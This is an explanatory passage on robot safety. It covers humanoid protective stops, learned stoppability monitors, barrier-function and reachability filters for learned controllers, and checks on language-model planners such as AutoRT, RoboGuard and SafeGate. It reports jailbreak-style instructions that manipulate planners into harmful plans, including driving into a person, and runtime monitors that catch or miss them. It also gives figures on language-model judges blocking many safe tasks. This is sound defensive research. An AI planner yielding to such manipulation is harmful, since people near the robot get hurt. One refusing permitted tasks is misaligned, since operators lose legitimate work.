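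The Siemens engineers tried to find out how much of the stop they could certify. They put a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller. These parts can reach performance level e (PL e). From there, the stop command goes by radio to an ordinary computer on the robot, which tells the balancing software to keep the robot standing still. Nobody has an hourly failure rate for that software, so the engineers claim no performance level for the complete stop. On such a robot, the stop command can bypass the task controller but still depends on the balancing software.

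### Makers' answers and the test data

Manufacturers have tried several ways round the problem. The descriptions in this table are all company claims.

| Robot | Weight | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit 5 | 129 kg | Moves aside, stands still, or sits with its motors off |
| Neura's 4NE1 | 80 kg | Tries to regain its balance, otherwise collapses onto itself |
| Dexmate's wheeled robots | Not given | Carry the battery and electronics in the base, so that they stay upright |

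Sitting has an advantage over standing still because a seated robot no longer needs its motors, so the safety controller can cut the power as it would on any other machine. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, Digit 5 slows as a person approaches, then stops, sits or switches off its motors if the distance keeps shrinking. The public evidence is thin. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) points to a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner, but one success doesn't show how often the robot fails.

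Mint reports that Neura's founder compared his robot's collapse to a building imploding. A robot that collapsed this way would fall close to its own feet, which helps a person two metres away. It helps someone crouching beside the robot less, because 80 kg would still come down near them.

Wheels are the most convincing way to keep a robot from falling when it stops on a flat floor. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. But a wheeled robot can tip if it brakes hard while holding a heavy load high, so Dexmate's assurance that its robot "will not fall" still needs testing. A robot that balances on two wheels also falls without power, as a legged one does.

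Researchers have begun to measure when a humanoid can stop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the "stoppability" of a robot's current state x as a probability:

V(x) = probability that the robot reaches a stable stance in time, without falling, hitting anything forbidden or overextending a joint

The state x includes the position and speed of every joint. If V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.99, the robot counts as stoppable. The team estimated V by starting a simulated robot from states recorded on a real one, triggering the stop, and noting whether it ended up standing. They then trained a neural network on the results, concentrating on borderline states where its errors were largest. The network runs while the robot works and triggers a stop as soon as its estimate of V falls below the threshold. If the threshold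 is high, the robot can usually still stop safely at that point. Sun and colleagues also ran the monitor on a real G1, but only for a known task and environment.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports a larger test. A simulated G1 came to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, taken from recorded human movements outside its training data. It failed from the other states, almost 6,500 of them. At this rate, a robot that had to stop ten times a day would fail about once every three days. A warehouse robot walking slowly should do better than one interrupted in unfamiliar movements, though oil on a real floor could make stopping harder. The method's estimator had a false-positive rate of 3.89%, which appears to mean that it judged the robot able to stop in about one in 26 of the states where it could not.

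According to the paper, forcing a robot upright in some of those states, such as a fast run or a sharp turn, can be worse than letting it fall under control.

### The unfinished standard

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and will leave out robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace. Wheeled robots that stay balanced without active control come under another ISO draft.

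In mid-2026 the standard was a committee draft open for consultation. In September, TecnoAndroid reported that it was still in committee review, with a vote by ISO's member countries to follow. Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which fits the expected publication in mid-2028. Digit 5 is expected to go on general sale at the end of 2027, which would be before the standard is published. European standards bodies are preparing to adopt the same text, and a Serbian listing, ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), links it to the new machinery regulation.

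### A person steps in front of a loaded humanoid

Suppose a Digit 5 walks down an aisle at 1 m/s with a 22.7 kg tote, the most it can lift repeatedly. Robot and tote together weigh about 152 kg. A packer comes towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react. If it stops under control, it takes another second to finish its step and stand still, and moves 0.5 m in that second. These timings are illustrative and do not come from Agility. Allowing 0.32 m for sensor and position errors, as in the earlier example, the robot's separation distance is 2.68 m, and the packer has just come within it.

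If the safety controller cuts the power, the robot could, at worst, topple forward like a rigid pole, 1.8 m tall and hinged at the feet. It would hit the floor about three quarters of a second later, with its head moving at about 7.5 m/s. By then the packer, who has kept walking, would be 1.2 m from the robot's feet, so the robot would fall on them. The fall would release roughly 1,400 joules, about as much as a 70 kg person falling two metres. Real knees would probably buckle and bring the robot down closer to its feet, but no one could be sure which way it would fall. For a power cut to be safe in the worst case, the packer would have to be about 3.6 m away when the robot detected them.

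A controlled stop brings the robot to a standstill in 1.1 seconds. By then the packer has walked all of the distance except the 0.32 m allowance, so even someone who never looked up has not walked into a moving machine. The robot is still holding the tote and still needs its motors.

The robot now has to sit down, which might take two more seconds. If the packer is still walking, the robot will be bending its knees and lowering a heavy tote right beside them. To be seated before the packer arrives, it would need another 3.2 m of warning, or about 5.9 m in all. In a busy aisle, a robot with a zone that long would spend much of its shift sitting. It would be better for the robot to stand still while the packer passes and sit only if they stay close. According to TecnoAndroid, Digit 5 crouches when someone comes very near, so safety depends heavily on how quickly and predictably it gets down.

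The controlled stop is much better as long as the legs, sensors and balancing software work. If a knee motor has failed, the robot may be unable to stand or sit, and can only try to fall away from the packer. Distance or a barrier then has to protect the packer.

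## Filters on the motions of learned controllers

A protective stop keeps the packer safe by interrupting the robot's work. Engineers can also put a safety filter between the task controller and the drives. The filter checks each proposed motion and changes or blocks it if it would break a limit. The research filters described below run on ordinary computers, and their developers claim no performance level for them. These filters could prevent many protective stops, but the robot would still need its safety controller.

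### Handing over to a simpler controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex arrangement in the 1990s. It gives a robot two controllers and a monitor. An unverified controller, which can be a neural network, drives the robot until the monitor predicts that the robot will breach a limit. A second controller then takes over, which is simple enough for engineers to prove how it will behave and may do nothing more than brake in a straight line. Engineers call this runtime assurance because it relies on checks made while the robot is running and needs no proof about the learned controller.

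The monitor must switch to the verified controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. Let R be the set of states from which it can do so. The monitor leaves the unverified controller running only if every state the robot could reach before the next check is in R.

Suppose the packers' walkway is forbidden to the tote robot, and the verified controller simply brakes. The monitor must then switch if

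d < v(Δ + T) + v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the walkway, v the highest speed the robot could reach before the next check, Δ the time between checks, T the reaction time and b the braking rate. With checks every 0.1 seconds, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the filter takes over from the learned controller when a robot heading for the walkway at 1.2 m/s is 0.72 m away from it.

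As with a separate safety controller, retraining the learned controller does not invalidate the proof. But the robot is left standing beside the walkway, and if the task controller regains control at once, it will drive the robot toward the walkway again. Engineers therefore require a wider margin before handing control back, and the task controller may need a new plan.

Switching also discards the whole command, including any part that was safe. A robot driving along its lane and drifting slightly towards the walkway needs only a small steering correction.

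### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function makes such small corrections possible. It is a function h(x) of the robot's physical state x, which is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For the tote robot, h can be the distance to the walkway in metres. The filter then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −a h(x)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and it is negative while the robot approaches. The engineer chooses a, which sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The robot may approach quickly when it is far from the walkway, but it must stop approaching at the edge, where h is zero. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h₀e^(−at), where h₀ is the starting margin. That bound is always positive, so a robot that starts outside the walkway stays outside.

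Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal:

minimise |u − u_proposed|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −a h(x)

Suppose a is 1 per second, the tote robot is 0.5 m from the walkway, and its learned controller proposes driving straight toward the walkway at 1.2 m/s. The condition lets the margin shrink at no more than 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m/s, so the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. If the controller keeps proposing the same motion, the robot will be 0.18 m from the walkway a second later and moving at 0.18 m/s. If the proposal also included 0.6 m/s along the lane, the filter would leave that part unchanged.

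*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compared a switching filter with a barrier filter on a robot arm moving an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. The switching filter prevented most of the lifting but hardly let the arm move the bag. The barrier filter removed the unsafe part of each command, and the arm slid the bag along the table. There is no simple formula for when sweets will spill, so the researchers trained a neural network to supply h. This extends filtering to hazards that are hard to calculate, but the proof no longer holds, because the network's values may be wrong.

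A filter's calculation is usually fast. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 0.356 milliseconds per command for a filter on a robot arm, about one forty-seventh of the time the learned controller needed.

The gentle approach takes longer. With *a* set to 1 per second, the tote robot needs 3.2 seconds to go from 1.2 m away from the walkway to 5 cm away, a distance it would cover in about one second at 1.2 m/s. A larger *a* would save time but leave less room for braking.

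Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, add that a function counts as a control barrier function only if the robot always has some command that satisfies the condition. Distance alone meets this requirement only if the robot can change its speed instantly. If the robot needs time to brake, the engineer can subtract the braking distance and use h = d − v²/(2b). At a distance of 0.5 m and a speed of 1.2 m/s, that leaves a margin of 0.14 m.

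### Reachability and shields

It is often hard to find a suitable h for a complicated robot. Reachability analysis computes the safe set directly from a model of how the robot moves. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, describe the best-known version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Leaving out a discount factor that they use for training, it assigns each state the value

V(x) = max over all ways of controlling the robot of [min over all future times of ℓ]

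where ℓ is the safety margin and is negative during a breach. If V(x) is zero or more, some way of controlling the robot keeps it safe indefinitely. If V(x) is negative, every way eventually leads to a breach.

This blocks less work than the simple barrier. A tote robot moving at 1.2 m/s can stop in 0.36 m, ignoring its reaction time, so at 0.5 m it is in a safe state and needs no correction yet. However, V is hard to compute. The exact method divides the states into a grid, which has 100 million cells if two position coordinates, heading and speed each take 100 values. For an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, the grid would have 10²⁸ cells. Researchers can train a neural network to estimate V without a grid or a model of the robot, but then they no longer have a proof.

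A shield does something similar for robots that choose from a list of actions. Shields are usually used in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe shields as preventing particular actions from being executed. To build one, engineers describe the warehouse as a finite set of states and list the possible results of every action. A program marks the forbidden states, then marks every state in which no action is sure to avoid a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. In the remaining states, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. It can also do this during training, so the robot does not have to collide with things to learn to avoid them.

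Shields can also enforce rules about order, such as keeping the robot out of a lane until another robot has left it. But each new detail multiplies the number of states. A floor of 1,000 cells with four headings and a full or empty gripper gives 8,000 states, and adding the position of one other robot raises the total to 8 million.

| Method | What engineers need beforehand | What they can prove | Computing time | Blocked work |
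|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified controller and the robot's possible movement between checks | The verified controller can always take over in time | Low | Loses the whole command at each switch |
| Control barrier function | A suitable h and the effect of each command on it | The robot never leaves the safe set | Often a few milliseconds per command | Slows the robot near the edge, where it can get stuck |
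| Reachability | A full model of the robot's motion | Exactly which states are still recoverable | Very high beforehand, low in use | Least, if computed exactly |
| Shield | A finite list of states, actions and results | The robot never enters a forbidden state on the list | Grows with the number of states, low in use | Blocks a whole cell if any part of it is forbidden |

All four proofs are about a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, so they apply to the real robot only as far as that model is accurate.

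### Tests on real arms

Since 2025, researchers have been attaching barrier filters to vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Barrier filters suit these models because a filter needs only the proposed movement, regardless of how the model produced it.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2026) tested two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct route. The team ran each combination 20 times. The task columns below count every completed task, even if the arm hit something on the way.

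| Setup | Runs without a collision | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary training | 0% | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter, ordinary training | 100% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, training on varied routes | 100% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, training on routes round obstacles | 100% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With ordinary training, the filter made π0.5 safe but almost useless. It pushed the arm off the direct route into positions that the training demonstrations had hardly covered, where the model's commands were unreliable. Training on demonstrations of curved and offset routes largely fixed this problem, even though the team recorded no more of them than ordinary ones and used no obstacles. Anyone who adds a filter to a working robot should therefore test the two together, and probably retrain the model.

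None of the 240 filtered runs in the table had a collision, but this result is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.25%. At that rate, a robot would collide two or three times a day if it made 200 such movements. The obstacles also stood still, and the filter protected only the arm's hand.

Moving obstacles are harder to avoid than fixed ones. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter on a small SO-101 arm that placed objects on a table while someone moved a bottle or box across its path. Over four tasks, each run four times with the filter and four times without, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered runs and 11 of 16 unfiltered runs. It completed the placement in 11 filtered runs and 13 unfiltered runs. The sample is small, but chance would seldom produce such a wide gap in contacts.

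Agarwal's filter models the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and checks these against a sixth ellipsoid around the hazard. In 99% of cases the calculation took no more than 2.2 milliseconds on a laptop processor. He also ran much larger simulations with moving and stationary hazards, in which the filter reduced collisions from 66% to 27% of runs. Task success barely changed, at 63% without the filter and 61% with it. The simulator counted a collision whenever the hazard shifted by more than a millimetre, so many of the remaining collisions were light touches. When he counted only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard, the rate fell from 54% to 13%.

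In simulations with stationary hazards, Agarwal also counted runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed at its task. These rose from 1.5% without a filter to 22% with one version of the filter. On a working robot, such failures would mean undelivered totes and calls for a person's help.

### Training the model to avoid danger

Some researchers train the model to avoid danger instead of correcting its motions afterwards. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately provoked many kinds of unsafe behaviour and then used reinforcement learning to constrain them. A model trained this way can plan a safe route from the start, so it should need fewer corrections.

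Tayal and Nambi object that this kind of training sets only a soft limit. It rewards task success, subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and adjusts the penalty until the average amount of unsafe behaviour is acceptable. An average limit of 0.01 breaches per delivery would still allow two breaches a day for a robot making 200 daily deliveries. Raising the penalty makes the robot more cautious everywhere, including where it was in no danger.

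Tayal and Nambi therefore train a network to estimate V, the reachability value described above. The model learns only to do its task in states that the network rates as safe, and only to return to safety in all other states. Across five test environments, this reduced measured unsafe behaviour by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, and raised task success by 13 percentage points. After training, the model runs without a filter. The safety ratings came from another AI model, which judged images on criteria such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Tayal and Nambi claim no guarantee, because the estimate of V contains errors.

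Huang and colleagues tested whether training can replace a filter. They ran the sponge task without the filter, using the π0.5 models that had learned varied routes or routes round obstacles. Respectively, 80% and 65% of runs were free of collisions with familiar obstacles, and 50% and 35% with unfamiliar ones. The same models had no collisions in either case when the filter was on. Similarly, in the simulated tests of *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), more varied training data made models safer but did not eliminate poor routes or misunderstandings of what was dangerous.

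At present, training improves task success more than the filter does, but the filter improves safety more, so a robot that works near people or fragile goods should have both.

### Where the guarantee fails

If the filter's model of the robot is wrong, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the model sets the tote robot's braking at 2 m/s², but a tote full of metal parts reduces it to 1.2 m/s². Travelling at 1.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.6 m to stop instead of 0.36 m. If the filter starts braking at the last moment the model allows, the robot ends up 0.24 m inside the walkway, even though the filter's calculations were correct for the modelled robot.

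The load also changes the robot's shape. Wilkinson and colleagues tested a filter that covered the whole arm in 1,600 simulated trials. When the filter also covered the object the arm was holding, 91% of runs were free of collisions, compared with 77% when it covered only the arm and 23% with no filter. A filter that covers only the arm would have the same problem with a tote that sticks out beyond the gripper.

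A robot with slow actuators can use up its margin before it starts to slow down. If the engineer sets a to 5 per second to save time, the simple distance barrier lets the robot approach at 1.2 m/s until it is 0.24 m from the walkway. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the robot reaches the edge before it slows at all, and then needs another 0.36 m to stop. With a at 1 per second, the filter starts slowing the robot 1.2 m from the walkway, which leaves enough room for the delay.

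Perception errors are probably the most common cause of failure, since the filter can only avoid obstacles that the robot's software has found. Hu and colleagues prove that their arm's hand can't hit an obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and enclosed all of it in an ellipsoid. In 1,600 simulated runs, the arm avoided collisions 69% of the time when it had its full range of movement, up from 17% without the filter. They attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, misplaced or undersized outlines, and parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover.

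Better perception reduces a filter's failures but does not eliminate them. In one of Agarwal's simulated conditions, the hazard slid 300 mm away during the run. The arm disturbed it in 30% of runs when the filter used only its starting position, 22% when the software tracked it by camera, and 18% when the simulator supplied its exact shape and motion. Even then, the filter had to approximate how the forearm would move, and it issued corrections only at intervals.

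A finer map of the surroundings takes longer to process. With a map of 3 cm cells, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter took 6.5 milliseconds per update on a powerful graphics card. With 1 cm cells it took 262 milliseconds, in which time an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 26 cm. They reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds by using small cells near the task and large ones elsewhere.

A filter can also work without a map. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes one for mobile robots that uses ordinary camera images and is trained to copy a filter with much fuller information. It reduced collisions in simulation and on real robots. But its barrier is learned, so engineers have to test it in each new building.

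Sometimes no safe command exists, such as when two people approach the robot from opposite sides or one person approaches faster than the robot can move away. In that case, Agarwal's software records the problem and carries out the model's original command uncorrected. This may be acceptable for a tabletop experiment, but a workplace robot should brake instead.

### Physical and semantic safety

A filter can provide only physical safety, because engineers have to express each hazard in positions, speeds or forces. Sinha and colleagues use the term "semantic safety" for cases where the hazard depends on what things mean. For example, serving peanuts is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an allergy, though the robot makes the same movements in both cases.

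Some of these hazards arise only from a combination. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes test instructions that resemble an ordinary kitchen task, in which a robot places a container of something flammable on a stove. The container, the stove and the movement are each harmless on their own, and a barrier function based on distances would have the same value whether the container held water or petrol.

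Engineers can turn some semantic rules into physical ones. For example, a rule against carrying liquids over electronics becomes a ban on entering the column of space above each laptop while the robot holds an open cup. The filter can then enforce the rule as strictly as any other limit. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that used barrier functions for semantic constraints.

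The same approach can help keep a robot to the objects in its assigned task. In Wilkinson and colleagues' simulations, the model sometimes moved the arm toward the wrong object, and the filter kept the arm away because only the correct object was exempt from the rule against contact. A warehouse could exempt only the tote on the current order. But if the system misread a label, the filter would let the robot take the wrong tote and block it from taking the right one. Agarwal found a similar error in 6 of 624 simulated runs. The software gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object.

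Sinha and colleagues place physical and semantic safety hazards on a spectrum, with no sharp boundary between the two, according to how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A collision depends little on context and does its harm at once, so it suits a filter that checks the next fraction of a second. If a hospital robot delivers a meal containing peanuts to the wrong bed, the patient may not eat it until an hour later, when the robot has left the ward. No single movement the robot made was unsafe.

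## Checks on plans written by language models

When a language model plans a robot's meal deliveries, a separate program can check each plan against the meal order before the robot moves. The program can detect a delivery to the wrong bed more easily from the plan than from the robot's movements, because the plan names the bed.

### From an instruction to permitted actions

Suppose the shift leader types "bring tote 417 to packing bench 3". Left free, the planner might answer with a paragraph of advice or with computer code containing any command at all. Engineers therefore give it a fixed list of actions with blanks to fill in, and a program discards everything else. A valid plan for the tote robot might be:

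1. go_to(rack 12)
2. pick(tote 417)
3. go_to(bench 3)
4. place(tote 417, bench 3)

The list has no action for pushing a pallet aside, so the planner can't order the robot to do that. But it can still order the wrong delivery. With 2,000 totes and 12 benches, these four lines allow 24,000 different deliveries, and only one is right.

Preconditions are facts a program must confirm before an action starts, and they limit which actions the robot can take. If 60 totes have open orders and there are 12 benches, requiring an open order leaves 720 possible deliveries. Also requiring the bench named in each order leaves 60, and requiring the order that the robot is working on leaves one. Numeric limits restrict quantities such as speed and weight, and they catch errors such as a planned speed of 12 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s.

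*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record for each action. The example record for gripping requires that the robot can see the object and that the arm is ready, rates the risk as medium, and lists letting go and pulling back as the way to undo the action. A program compares each request with the record and the site's rules, then allows, changes or refuses the request, or refers it to a person. Changing the request is often the most useful option, since a robot that asks to drive too fast can drive more slowly instead.

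These checks depend on software that divides work into named actions. A vision-language-action model produces movements directly, so there is no plan for a program to check. Qin and colleagues suggest putting a language-model planner above such models. A program can then check each action the planner chooses, while a motion filter limits how the arm performs it.

### Rules for the model to read

The simplest check is to give the model written rules. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach at Google DeepMind, where 53 one-armed robots gathered training data in four office buildings over seven months. A language model read a description of what each robot saw and proposed tasks for it to try. The robots made about 77,000 attempts.

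Ahn and colleagues called their rules a robot constitution. Three of them adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. From highest to lowest priority, a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself and must obey orders. Asimov put obedience before self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues reversed the two because they worried more about people asking for tasks that would damage the robots. Taken literally, their ranking would let a robot disobey a person to protect itself, but it didn't affect the emergency stop, which was a physical button. The remaining rules excluded tasks that involved living things, sharp objects, electrical equipment or objects heavier than a book, and tasks that needed two arms.

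The model received the rules twice, once in the prompt for proposing tasks and again in a second prompt for accepting or rejecting each one. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the researchers judged 31 unsuitable. With the second prompt, the model rejected 17 of these and accepted the other 14, which the people steering the robots then rejected. The model also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks.

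Ahn and colleagues then set up harder scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were acceptable. With the rules in the first prompt, 35 of 50 were acceptable. With the rules in both prompts, 30 tasks passed and 25 of those were acceptable, so one approved task in six was still unsuitable. The second check did much better when the team deliberately asked for bad tasks, catching 34 of 36, probably because those tasks broke the rules more obviously.

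Newer models probably follow such rules more reliably than models from 2024. But a rule in a prompt only makes a forbidden task less likely, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. They also limited the force on the robots' joints, removed dangerous objects, and kept a person within sight of every robot that wasn't behind a barrier.

### Rules tied to the scene

People can manipulate a language-model planner into writing plans that it would normally refuse to write, so a check should not rely on the planner's judgement. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a second language model that never receives the user's instruction. This model receives a few general rules, the robot's list of actions and a map of nearby places and objects. It uses them to write specific rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about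 order and time.

For the tote robot, a general rule about hazardous areas might become

G(!go_to(walkway))

where G means "always" and ! means "not". A rule against blocking a fire door might become

G(go_to(fire_door) → F(!go_to(fire_door)))

where F means "at some later point". The robot may go to the fire door, but it must then go somewhere else.

An ordinary program then checks each action in the plan against these rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the program replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them all. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage never passes a plan that breaks the written rules. The proof does not cover whether the model wrote the right rules, and RoboGuard's failures came from rules that were missing or wrong. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the team stopped the model from reasoning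 step by step, the share of unsafe plans that got through rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The rules also have to cover the side effects of actions. In the team's action list, "inspect" makes the robot drive to the object, so banning only "go to" would not keep the robot out of an area.

RoboGuard updates its rules as the robot's map changes. In one test, a real wheeled robot was told to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone, RoboGuard added a rule that kept the robot away from them. It would not have added that rule if the camera software had missed the person.

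In simulation, with instructions designed to manipulate the planner, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share was 5.2% when the software generating those instructions also had access to RoboGuard's internal workings. On the real robot, none of 35 harmful instructions succeeded. RoboGuard blocked no safe tasks, but the ones tested, such as counting chairs or finding a lost computer, were far from breaking its rules.

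### Task contracts

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks instructions before planning begins. A language model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for harm that might follow later. It considers first the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. It must also list missing information, which for a hospital meal could include the patient's allergies.

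A fixed program then makes the decision. It rejects the task if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers the task, usually by asking a question, if important information is missing or if nobody has yet written safety conditions for a hazard the language model found. Otherwise it authorises the task, even if the model has completely overlooked a hazard.

Each authorised task gets a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold all the time, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions halt the robot if they ever become true. A contract for tote 417 might look like this:

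| Kind | Condition |
|---|---|
| Invariant | The robot is in the storage zone, the packing zone or the marked lane |
| Invariant | The time is between 6:00 and 22:00 |
| Invariant | The gripper is empty or holds tote 417 |
| Invariant | The speed is no more than 1.2 m/s |
| Guard on every action | The action is on the permitted list, and the order came from the shift leader or the order system |
| Guard on picking | The barcode reads 417, the order is still open, the gripper is empty and at least ten minutes remain before 22:00 |
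| Guard on placing | The robot has scanned the code on bench 3, and the bench is clear |
| Abort | Anyone or anything has sent a stop signal |
| Abort | The lifted weight differs from the recorded weight by more than 1 kg |
| Abort | The robot's position is uncertain by more than 0.3 m |

After an abort, the robot stays halted until an authorized person restarts it. The ten-minute guard is needed because the time invariant alone could halt the robot in the middle of the lane at 22:00 while it is still holding a tote.

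SafeGate first tests the plan without moving the robot. Let a₁ to aₙ be the planned actions, s₀ the starting state and sᵢ the predicted state after action aᵢ. The plan passes if every invariant holds in every state, every guard on aᵢ holds in sᵢ₋₁, and no abort condition is true in any state. If the planner has written bench 4 instead of bench 3, the guard on the placing action fails. The planner can then repair the plan, but after a set number of failed attempts SafeGate refuses the task.

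While the robot works, SafeGate tests the same conditions against the robot's current information about its surroundings. If the camera software misreads 471 as 417, the plan still looks correct, but the barcode guard should stop the robot from picking up the wrong tote. If the barcode is also wrong, the tote's weight may reveal the error.

SafeGate runs these tests before and after each action. A 40-metre drive down the lane is a single action and takes 33 seconds at 1.2 m/s, so the robot could leave the lane and return during the drive and still pass both tests.

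### Results on hazardous instructions

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 of their own instructions, grouped as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with two language models acting as sole judges, and with SELP, an earlier system that checks plans against logical constraints.

| Checker | Unsafe tasks let through, of 100 | Safe tasks blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
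| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

SafeGate blocked six safe tasks, deferring four and rejecting two. If it blocked safe tasks at the same rate in use, a robot given 200 safe instructions a day would have about 14 of them blocked. SafeGate let through none of the 100 unsafe tasks, which is an excellent result, though a test of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3% of unsafe tasks getting through.

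RoboGuard did far worse here than in its own tests, where its general rules closely matched the harmful behaviours. Many of the new hazards came from missing information or from what might happen after the task, which those rules hardly covered. The comparison also favours SafeGate, since its developers wrote the instructions and the library of hazards and ran the rival systems themselves. In a further 30 simulated scenarios, all of them hazardous, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard authorised 28. A program that refused every task would have scored the same as SafeGate.

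SafeGate was weaker on ambiguous instructions, where the right response was to defer and ask for clarification. It deferred only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. This suggests that SafeGate will often fail to ask for necessary details, such as what is in a bottle that a robot has been told to bring to someone.

Planners without a separate check can do much worse. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, another set of hazardous tasks, on which the most cautious system refused only 10%. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but a model probably refuses more when its only job is to judge an instruction than when its job is to carry one out.

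### Checking while the robot works

Qin and colleagues move all these checks into a separate governance layer, which is the only route from the planner to the robot. It checks each request in advance, monitors the action while it runs, and handles recovery, human approval and record-keeping. If the layer fails, the robot stops.

The team tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials with an arm on a mobile base. In about half, the planner requested an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. The layer intercepted 96.2% of these requests and blocked no authorised ones. Simple fixed rules intercepted 59.5%. The team also built its own versions of AutoRT's and RoboGuard's checks, and both also intercepted 96.2%, because all three used the same rules for checking requests in advance.

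The governance layer's advantage came after an action had started. In the other trials, the robot began a permitted action that then became unsafe, for example because it gripped too hard or a person came close. With checks only in advance, the robot carried on unsafely in all of these trials, compared with 22.2% with the governance layer. The layer also recovered from 90.7% of failures such as a missed grip, compared with 33.4% for a robot without it.

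Suppose the planners in a warehouse make 50 unauthorised requests a day. A miss rate of 3.8% lets through 50 × 0.038 = 1.9, or about two a day and nearly 500 in a year of 250 working days. If the misses were random, only one day in seven would pass without any. In the simulation, though, they came from one kind of request, those that were acceptable in one setting and forbidden in another, such as an action allowed only in some environments. A rule with a gap will miss the same request every time, so a warehouse whose planners keep making that request could have far more than two misses a day, while another warehouse might have none.

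The simulated rates may not carry over to real workplaces. Qin and colleagues tested no real robot, chose the violations themselves, and made each type equally common. They also drew a clear line between permitted and forbidden requests, so the layer blocked nothing it should have allowed, but they expect wrongful refusals in practice.

The figure of 22.2% depends even more on their choices. They set the chance of noticing a violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment. These settings average 60% and, as expected, the layer detected 61.3% of violations. When they set the chance to 100%, unsafe continuation fell to zero. They warn that greater sensitivity causes more false alarms, but don't give a false-alarm rate. With the chance set to zero, unsafe continuation was 79.6% instead of 100%, so detection can't explain the whole improvement. The trials are good evidence that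 a robot needs checks while it works, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often those checks would succeed.

The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it checked for this only in environments that people share with the robot. Protecting people must remain the job of the safety controller and its scanners.

### A second model or fixed rules

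The four designs differ in how much they leave to a language model:

| Design | What makes the decision | Checks during the work | Likely cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT's constitution | A model that has read the rules | Human supervision | The model misapplies a rule |
| RoboGuard | A program, using rules a model wrote for the scene | Rechecks plans as the map changes | The model leaves out a rule |
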